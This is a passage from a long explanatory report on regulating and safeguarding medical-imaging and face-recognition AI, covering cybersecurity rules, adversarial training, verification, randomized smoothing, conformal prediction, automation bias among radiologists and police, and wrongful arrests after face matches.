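Section 524B, which the US Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, makes several of these measures compulsory. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, which includes most imaging AI. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance*, makers must show "reasonable assurance" that a device and its related systems are secure. They must also supply a component inventory, a plan for finding and disclosing flaws, and security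 updates.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to comply and recommends signed updates, access control and logging. The agency reissued the guidance in February mainly to match its new quality management rules, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026).

IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard from 2021, covers how companies develop and maintain health software. It requires them to analyse threats, check bought-in components, test for security and handle reported flaws. These requirements apply to the company's process, so a company can meet them and still sell a product with a serious flaw.

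The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, including cameras, but exempts medical devices, which have their own EU rules. Makers must now report severe incidents and any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues note in *Get Ready* (2026) that disclosure was previously mostly voluntary. Makers do not have to report a flaw that a researcher finds in his own camera until an attacker exploits it. The requirements for secure design take effect later (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

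| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | New US applications for connected medical devices | Binding since 29 March 2023 |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | How to meet section 524B | Not binding; current version dated 3 February 2026 |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | Development and upkeep of health software | Voluntary unless a regulator or buyer requires it |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Connected products on the EU market, except medical devices | Binding since 11 September 2026 |
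| Cyber Resilience Act, secure design | The same products | Binding from 11 December 2027 |

These rules leave large gaps. Section 524B does not apply to a scanner that the FDA authorised before March 2023 until its maker applies for approval of a significant change, and hospitals keep scanners for many years. The European act applies to cameras in London or Bakersfield only if the maker also sells that model in the EU.

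The rules also apply mainly to manufacturers, but many of the imaging servers are probably open because of how hospitals and clinics installed them. Yaben and colleagues conclude that each exposed system is either an uncertified product or a certified one whose owner doesn't follow the manufacturer's security instructions. Data protection law already requires those owners to secure patient records.

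## Robustness guarantees and when a model should abstain

Protecting a hospital's network does not stop its model from misreading images. Developers can limit the damage by trying to bound how much an image must change before the model's answer changes, or by letting the model abstain and pass the case to a person.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training builds the attacker's search into the training process. For each training image, the computer first looks for the small change δ that raises the penalty L the most. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the penalty on the altered image:

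minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(x + δ, y; θ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. They move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the penalty, trim the total change back to the limit γ, and repeat. Training with ten such steps per image takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, measured the gains and losses from adversarial training on five sets of medical images. They allowed changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. In training, they penalized wrong answers on the clean image and, five times as heavily, any difference between the answers on the clean and altered images. Under a strong attack, the ordinary models got almost nothing right, while the adversarially trained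 ones were right 57% to 74% of the time. The table gives their accuracy without an attack on two of the sets.

| Images | Training | Clean images | Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Bowel tissue | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

A second experiment helps explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The team altered each training image so that an ordinary model would mistake it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged and the labels wrong. Yet a new model trained only on this set classified 59% of unaltered bowel-tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. So the faint patterns that attackers exploit also contain real information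 about the diagnosis, and adversarial training discourages the network from using them.

The gain on degraded images is encouraging, but it did not appear for pneumonia X-rays. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the team did not try the simpler remedy of training directly on blurred and noisy images.

Developers of robust models seldom report how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 published models. Where an ordinary model of exactly the same design could be found, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the data and the attack. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, correctly classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of attacked ones.

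Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a developer can usually say only that a particular attack failed to find a harmful change. This is weak reassurance because stronger attacks have broken many published defences.

### Proving that no small change works

Formal verification tries to prove that no change to an image within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. The simplest method follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose pixel a can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and pixel b anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and a neuron computes 2a − b. Its output must lie between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The computer repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible final score for "collapsed lung" is above the threshold,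 no permitted change can make the model miss it.

The ranges are often too wide to prove anything, because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If two neurons both pass on pixel a and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

Better verification tools bound each neuron's output with sloping lines instead of fixed limits, and split problems they cannot solve into smaller ones. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. If the tool cannot determine whether a neuron's input will be negative or positive, it examines the two cases separately. Thirty such neurons may produce over a billion combinations, which is why verification can take so long.

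Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of this year's contest between such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit that was often under two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came a close second. The table shows how the winner did on some of the problems.

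| Network's task | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, by a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Indoor objects, with a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
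| Large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network of 138 million weights is larger than many used to read X-rays, so size alone no longer rules out verification. But some of those 18 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. More than a third of the problems for vision transformers, a newer design, remained unsolved even though those networks were tiny by comparison. None of the problems came from medical imaging or face recognition, and models that draft radiology reports typically have billions of weights.

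Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. The competition included six networks that their developer had trained to be provable. The best of these for changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 66.0% of the network's answers were both correct and stable. For changes of up to 8 levels, another network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% of its answers could be proved correct and stable.

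Verification tools can themselves be wrong. The judges marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. Nobody refuted them, but the problems' designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a faulty proof would have been hard to expose. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, and regulators should want such proofs before relying on a verification result.

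### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a network of any size without analysing its weights. It adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs them all through the network and takes the most common output. The noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against, so it tends to mask them.

Let pA be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, pB the probability of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that no alteration smaller than R can change the result of the vote, where:

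R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

The proof is easiest with two possible answers, so that pB = 1 − pA and R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). An alteration δ shifts every noisy copy by a distance ‖δ‖. Among all networks that give the winning answer on a share pA of the original copies, the share falls most for one with a flat boundary between the two answers, perpendicular to the shift. Even that network gives the winning answer on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted copies. This share exceeds one half whenever ‖δ‖ < R, so the vote stays the same.

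With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, the guarantee covers changes of up to 1.16 ÷ √(224 × 224) = 0.0052 per pixel, or roughly 1.3 of 255 grey levels. If the attacker changes only a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 15 levels there. It might cover a faint false nodule but would not cover a bright one.

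Noise with σ = 0.5 is very strong, since the full range from black to white is 1. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. With σ = 0.25, accuracy was 67%, and 49% of answers were both correct and provably stable for R = 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%. They argue that larger images tolerate more noise because shapes remain visible. That is plausible for a dog or a car, but noise may hide a hairline fracture at any image size.

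The guarantee is also slow to compute, because the computer has to estimate pA by counting the model's answers on noisy copies of the image. Even if the model gives the same answer for every copy, it takes about 690 copies to be 99.9% sure that pA is at least 0.99. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. At that speed, the 50,465 faces that passed the cameras at Oxford Circus in July would have taken 64 days. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of this sampling with direct calculation in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, and cut the computation per image nearly tenfold. That would make smoothing practical for an X-ray, but still too slow for scanning a crowd.

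### New scanners and turned heads

A guarantee of this kind covers only slightly altered versions of an image, and most differences that arise in practice are much larger. If a new scanner makes every pixel ten grey levels brighter, the size of the change is 224 × 10/255, or about 8.8, which is more than seven times R in the example. The model may still give the right answer, but the guarantee no longer applies.

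When a man turns his head, his eyes and nose move to different pixels and one ear disappears. An officer sees the same person, but the two pictures have little in common pixel by pixel. The competition's moving-camera problems came closest to this, but they covered movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

A guarantee also does not make an answer correct. A program that answered "no cancer" for every scan would be guaranteed against alterations of any size, because none could change its answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness, that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then protects the wrong answer. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing how much they need to alter an image, and that users who trust the word "guaranteed" may neglect other precautions.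 In their view, the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a hospital could act on. It would be a reasonable ground for sending an image to a radiologist.

### How often ordinary disturbances change the answer

Probabilistic robustness replaces the question of whether any harmful change exists with the question of how common such changes are. For an image x with the correct label y, it is the probability that the model f still gives the correct answer after a random disturbance δ:

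probabilistic robustness of x = P( f(x + δ) = y )

A tester estimates the probability that a model answers correctly on a disturbed image by generating many disturbed versions of each image and counting the correct answers. With 1,000 versions, the estimate for one image is accurate to within about three percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues tested how six simulated disturbances, including blur and changes in brightness and tissue stain, affected two standard networks. They used a public set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes, keeping 7,180 for testing. Motion blur did the most damage, cutting the smaller network's accuracy to 40%. The larger network was more accurate on out-of-focus images (72% against 66%), but no better on images with motion blur or altered colour saturation. A hospital therefore can't assume that the most accurate model on clean images will also be the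 most accurate on poor ones.

An average of 40% could mean that every image fails more than half the time, or that 60% of images always fail and the rest never do. In the second case, staff might learn to recognise the vulnerable images. The result also depends on which disturbances the testers choose and how strong they make them. Like any average over random tests, the measure is stronger evidence about reliability than about security.

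### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model's confidence can identify the doubtful answers on which it should abstain, but only if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is correct. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct.

Testers check calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, by grouping answers with similar confidence. If 200 X-rays have an average confidence of 85% and the model is right on 140 of them, or 70%, the gap is 15 points. Developers can often shrink this gap without retraining by adjusting the scores on a separate set of labelled images. But a well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 0.6% of people had cancer, a screening model that gave everyone a 0.6% chance of having it would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish those with cancer from those without.

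Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried to bound how large the gap in each group could become if someone altered the images slightly:

gap ≤ observed gap + √(ln(2/α) ÷ 2m) + L × R

Here m is the number of images in the group, α is the accepted chance of error, R is the size of the alteration and L is how fast confidence changes as the image changes. For the 200 X-rays, with α at 5%, the second term is about 10 points. If an alteration can shift confidence by 5 points, the bound is 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 points, so answers given with 85% confidence might be right only 55% of the time.

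The researchers estimated L from the slope at each image, so the bound is approximate rather than strictly proven. They tested it on 11 sets of medical images. For one standard network, the bound held in at least 95% of groups on eight sets. On the other three, where the test images differed from the training images, it held in only 23% to 57% of groups, depending on the disturbance. Confidence is therefore least trustworthy at new sites, where hospitals would most like to rely on it.

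### How many cases to refer

Suppose a well-calibrated model reads 1,000 films. It is 99% confident about 600 of them, 95% confident about 240 and 75% confident about 160. The hospital can choose how many of the lowest-confidence films to send to a radiologist instead of relying on the model's answer.

| Films referred | Films the model decides | Expected errors by the model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
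| None | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% |
| 160 | 840 | 18 | 2.1% |
| 400 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |

Referring the first 160 films avoids 40 errors, or one for every four films, but referring the next 240 avoids only 12, or one for every 20. Where to stop depends on how much a radiologist's time costs, how much harm an error does, and how often radiologists misread referred films. The hospital should count missed disease separately, because all six remaining errors could be ill patients whom the model classified as healthy with high confidence.

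Low confidence will not catch every unsuitable image. A model trained to choose between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" has to divide its confidence between those two answers, even if someone sends it an X-ray of a foot. Detecting unfamiliar images needs a separate test. A common one takes the list of numbers z that the network computes just before its final answer and measures how far it lies from the average μ for the training images:

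d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how the training images vary, so a deviation counts more in directions where they vary little. The developer might set the limit on d so that 5% of ordinary images exceed it.

When unfamiliar images are rare, a 5% false alarm rate means that most flagged images are ordinary. If ten images in 10,000 are unfamiliar and the test catches nine, it also sends about 500 ordinary ones to a radiologist. The test may also miss images that matter, such as a scan showing a rare tumour, because a network trained only to find pneumonia tends to discard details that are irrelevant to pneumonia. Hospitals should start with a simpler check of the image file, which usually records the patient's age, the body part and the make of machine. A few lines of ordinary code can reject anything outside the intended use.

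### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a guarantee about its error rate, even if the model is badly calibrated. The developer needs a set of labelled cases that were not used in training, say 999 chest X-rays. For each case, the developer calculates a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label.

The developer then sorts the 999 scores and, for an error target of 5%, sets the cut-off at the 950th smallest, since (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. If that score is 0.70, the software lists, for each new film, every label with a surprise score of 0.70 or less, meaning every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

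A film that scores 0.83 for a collapsed lung gets one label, because "no collapse" has a probability of only 0.17. A film that scores 0.55 gets both labels, so the software abstains and a radiologist decides.

If the new film comes from the same source as the 999, its surprise score for the correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks among theirs. It has a 95% chance of ranking in the first 950, so the list includes the correct label at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds regardless of how the network works, and the calculation takes almost no computing time.

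The 5% error rate applies to all films, including those on which the software abstains by listing both labels. Such a list always contains the right label, so if 200 of 1,000 films get both labels, the 50 expected errors all fall among the other 800. The error rate for films that the model decides alone is then 6.25%. The 95% coverage is also an average over possible sets of calibration films. With one particular set of 999, the true coverage will usually lie between about 93.6% and 96.3%.

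The guarantee also does not hold within each group of patients. Suppose 90% of patients are adults and 10% are children. If the list contains the right label for 97% of adults and 77% of children, the overall figure is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. The software meets its target even though the list omits the right label for nearly one child in four. The problem is worse for rare diseases. If fewer than 5% of the people screened have cancer, a program that never flagged anyone would meet the 5% error target and miss every case.

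Developers can restore the guarantee for a group by calculating a separate cut-off from that group's cases, but they need enough cases, which is difficult for rare diseases. The same reasoning applies to false alerts in face recognition. To guarantee that at most one passer-by in 100,000 triggers a false alert, a police force would need scores from at least 99,999 people who are not on the watchlist.

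Distribution shift removes the guarantee because the new films don't come from the same source as the calibration films. If a new scanner produces softer images, the surprise score for the correct label might exceed 0.70 on 15% of films instead of 5%. The error rate would be 15%, but the software would still report 95% confidence. The hospital would discover this only by labelling some films from the new scanner, and with enough of them it could calculate a new cut-off. An attacker can break the guarantee in the same way by choosing images unlike the calibration set.

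### A simpler system in reserve

When a model abstains, something else has to take over. Nesti and colleagues pair a neural network with a backup controller in a design called the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment. A safety monitor tracks the machine's state and determines when to switch from the network to the backup, which is simple enough for engineers to check.

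The researchers ran the network and the safety functions on one chip but in separate compartments, so that an intruder in the network's software could not easily reach the monitor. They tested the design on a pendulum that the controller had to keep upright and on a small rover. For the pendulum, they calculated the range of positions from which the simple controller could still recover, and the monitor had to switch to that controller before the pendulum left the range. For the rover, the monitor enforced limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. A late answer also counted as a failure.

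The design works because the monitor can detect danger without relying on the network, and because the simple controller can always reach a safe state. In a hospital, triage software comes closest to meeting both conditions. If the software fails, the hospital can go back to reading films in order of arrival or by the urgency the referring doctor assigned. The monitor could be a short program that checks whether the machine and patient fall within the intended use, whether the image is badly exposed, whether a score arrived within two minutes, and whether the share of films flagged that day is far from normal.

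If an image reconstruction model abstains, the hospital can use the older reconstruction software, which radiologists know well. But a quick scan may not collect enough measurements for that software, so the hospital would have to scan the patient again.

Software that reports some scans without a radiologist is the hardest case, because no simple, checkable program finds cancer. The only backup is a radiologist, and referrals may arrive all at once. A department that handles 400 films a day can easily absorb a 5% referral rate, or 20 films. If a scanner update makes every image look unfamiliar, the monitor will refer all 400 on the same morning. A hospital that had cut its staff because it expected about 20 referrals a day would not have enough radiologists to read them.

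In surveillance, the right fallback depends on what happens to a person when the software abstains. At an airport gate, an officer checks the traveller's passport instead, so an impostor gains little by making the system abstain. Similarly, staff can search a bag when a weapon scanner abstains. On the street, a monitor could reject faces that are too dark, small or blurred to compare reliably, and suspend alerts if they became suspiciously frequent. That would protect innocent passers-by from poor matches, but a wanted man who keeps his head down would also walk past without triggering an alert.

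## Radiologists and police officers as a check on the model

Hospitals and police forces often answer doubts about a model by saying that a person makes the final decision. This is reassuring only if that person tends to be right when the model is wrong. A radiologist can read 95% of films correctly and still misread most of the films the model gets wrong, which are the only ones where her check can correct the model.

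### When a second opinion removes errors

Suppose a model and a radiologist each miss 10% of cancers, and the hospital recalls a patient if either of them finds something. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1% of cancers. If the radiologist misses half of the cancers that the model misses, together they miss 5%.

A radiologist and a model can err on the same case because some tumours are faint and hard for anyone to see. They can also do so because the radiologist has seen the model's answer and shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

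Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, measured how much a second reader corrects. Five radiologists and a commercial AI product served as first readers of mammograms from 220 women. Four other radiologists saw the first reader's marks before deciding. The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings. The human first readers found 84% of cancers, so second readers of the same ability would have caught about 44 of the 52 if errors were independent, but they caught 20. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly, so the net gain was seven.

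The radiologists did better with false alarms, removing 193 of 394 and adding 55. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a colleague, so they were not especially deferential to software. Even so, final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms.

The errors a person can correct also depend on what he gets to see. An officer who reviews face matches sees only the people the software flagged, so he can reject a false match but cannot notice a wanted man the software missed. To judge a match, he also needs time and some evidence besides the match itself.

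### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

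| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures overstate the harm to expect in a hospital. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated. Nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong, and the comparison is with readers who got correct advice, not readers working alone, so some of the gap is the benefit of correct advice.

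A newer study used a real product and did test the same readers without it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases.

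The software's false alarms did not mislead them in the same way. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, possibly because the marks came with scores and low scores reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram where the AI's highest score was 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when reading it alone, and two did with AI. Such reassurance would be dangerous when the model has missed a cancer.

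The study was a small pilot that selected cases on which the AI was wrong, so it does not measure the net effect of using AI. If a model misses 15 of every 100 cancers, and readers' detection rate on those 15 falls from 71% to 39%, readers would miss about five more cancers. The software would still help overall if it led readers to find more than five of the other 85 that they would otherwise have missed.

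A simulation from Milan suggests that having radiologists read the images before they see the AI's answer is not enough to keep it from misleading them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms after the researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong rating in 36% of cases. When they saw it after making their own assessment, they switched from a correct answer to the wrong one in 34%.

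Adding a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI roughly halved both figures. But the heatmap session came last for every reader, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Pesapane, the radiologist who led the study, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that heatmaps show which areas influenced the model but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

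### Who benefits from AI help

A hospital might want to give the software only to the radiologists who need it. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) looked for ways to identify them among 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist rated how likely a disease was from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured error as the distance from the reference answer. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points. With AI, the largest drop in a radiologist's average error was 1.4 points, and the largest rise was 1.3.

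Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI help. Skill did not predict it either when the researchers measured skill on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another. If both are measured on the same X-rays, the weakest readers appear to benefit most, because a radiologist who has bad luck on a set will probably do better on it next time, with or without help. Whether the AI was right did matter, since its errors made the radiologists less accurate.

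This conflicts less with Dratsch's results than it seems to, because Yu's team measured the overall effect of mostly useful advice, whereas Dratsch's table isolates the effect of bad advice, which experience may help a reader resist. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, false AI alarms cut the share of healthy scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. But even experienced readers in the Nottingham eye-tracking study missed more cancers when the AI had missed them, so a hospital should not rely on seniority as its safeguard.

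### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A doctor who works with AI every day may gradually become worse at working without it (deskilling). She would then be less able to catch the software's errors or take over when it fails.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera and AI marks possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards, as HMP Global Learning Network reports. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so something other than AI may explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics adopted AI. Doctors may have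 searched less carefully because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

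| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In an analysis that adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 1.03 times the original odds for the inexperienced group and 0.93 times for the experienced group. The lower limits of the 95% confidence intervals were 0.79 and 0.76. The 2025 study had estimated 0.69, so the Norwegian trial would probably have detected a loss that large but could have missed a smaller one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. Deskilling is a reasonable worry, but present evidence does not establish it, and neither study involved radiologists.

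### Choosing among lookalikes

When police search a database for a face from a camera image, an officer has to decide whether any of the listed candidates is the suspect, a task people do poorly. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed Australian passport staff a photograph and eight candidates that face recognition software had chosen from more than a million passport pictures. Half of the lists included the right person. Staff who used such software in their daily work were right 48% of the time, the same as untrained volunteers, while specialist facial examiners were right 69% of the time. Length of service made no difference, but individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so a police force could gain a lot by testing people before giving them the job.

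The candidates are hard to reject because the software has picked them for their resemblance to the suspect. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like him to fool an officer. A detective following a tip-off would rarely come across such a person by chance. A database of 19 million photographs, the size of the UK police's, would contain about 190 of them, and the search is designed to find them. If the suspect isn't in the database, the search can return only lookalikes.

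The officer's agreement adds little evidence when the software returns close lookalikes, because he and the software both judge how alike two faces look. Suppose that before he looks, there is an even chance that the top candidate is the culprit, and that he says "same person" for 90% of true matches. If he said so for only 5% of wrong candidates, then by Bayes' rule his agreement would multiply the odds by 90 ÷ 5 = 18 and raise the probability to 95%. If the candidates are such close lookalikes that he says so for 45% of the wrong ones, his agreement only doubles the odds and raises the probability to 67%.

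People can make more errors when they see a wrong answer from the software. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, then see a system's answer and decide again. On the pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45%, depending on how long they had seen the faces, because they abandoned correct first answers.

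After a live alert in the street, the officer meets the person, who can explain who he is. Police in Catford discovered their false match this way. A search after the event lacks this advantage and may lead instead to a warrant and an arrest far away.

### Arrests after a face match

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, said they had used facial recognition to link her to the suspect in a bank fraud. Lipps denies ever visiting North Dakota, and bank records place her in Tennessee when the fraud happened (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

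Prosecutors dismissed the charges, and she left jail in December. Ratanpal and ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) report that she spent six months in custody, and Fox News' *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026) reports nearly six. She was arrested in July, so she was in custody for at most six months and possibly little more than four.

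Fargo's police chief admitted in March 2026 that his department had made errors in the investigation. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the case was still open. In September she sued the city and a detective for $10 million. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) summarises her central allegation that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it. The chief's admission doesn't settle that claim, and the city has declined to comment on the lawsuit.

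Another lawsuit concerns Jacksonville Beach, Florida, where police were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in 2023. Software matched a picture of the suspect to a man named Dillon, who told police he had been more than 300 miles away. They arrested him anyway, and the authorities later cleared him, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). He and his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union allege that police let the software "stand in for an investigation". CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, also faults police for treating a list of candidates as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate.

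Many police forces already have a rule against arresting someone on a face recognition match alone. Yet officers routinely arrested the likeliest match without first investigating for themselves, according to *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), which cites a *Washington Post* investigation. EFF, which published the article, wants to ban police use of the technology.

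On 6 November 2026, Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that the US Constitution forbids police to arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The ruling came in Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

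The ruling lets the case continue and denies Kilmer, for now, the immunity that often protects officials from lawsuits. It does not establish Osorio's allegation that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and will be able to contest that claim. The decision comes from one district judge and does not bind other courts.

The judge also wrote that there was "good reason" to think the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A court that issues a warrant is meant to be another human check, but it usually sees only what the detective chooses to write down, and it cannot question a face search that he leaves out.

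### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In the case behind the Maryland lawsuit over a bag of Doritos, police came even though human reviewers had caught the error. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Omnilert told the BBC that its review team took the object for a gun and passed the image to the school system's safety team within seconds. That team saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert.

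The principal missed that the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Armed officers handcuffed and searched the boy and found no weapon.

Two sets of people had reviewed the image by then. The software had already labelled it as a gun when Omnilert's staff saw it, and the label may have influenced them. The safety team correctly cancelled the alert, but the call to the police still went through people who were acting on the first alert. Omnilert said afterwards that the process had functioned as intended. That fairly describes the review, but the system as a whole should have made it impossible to request armed police on a cancelled alert.

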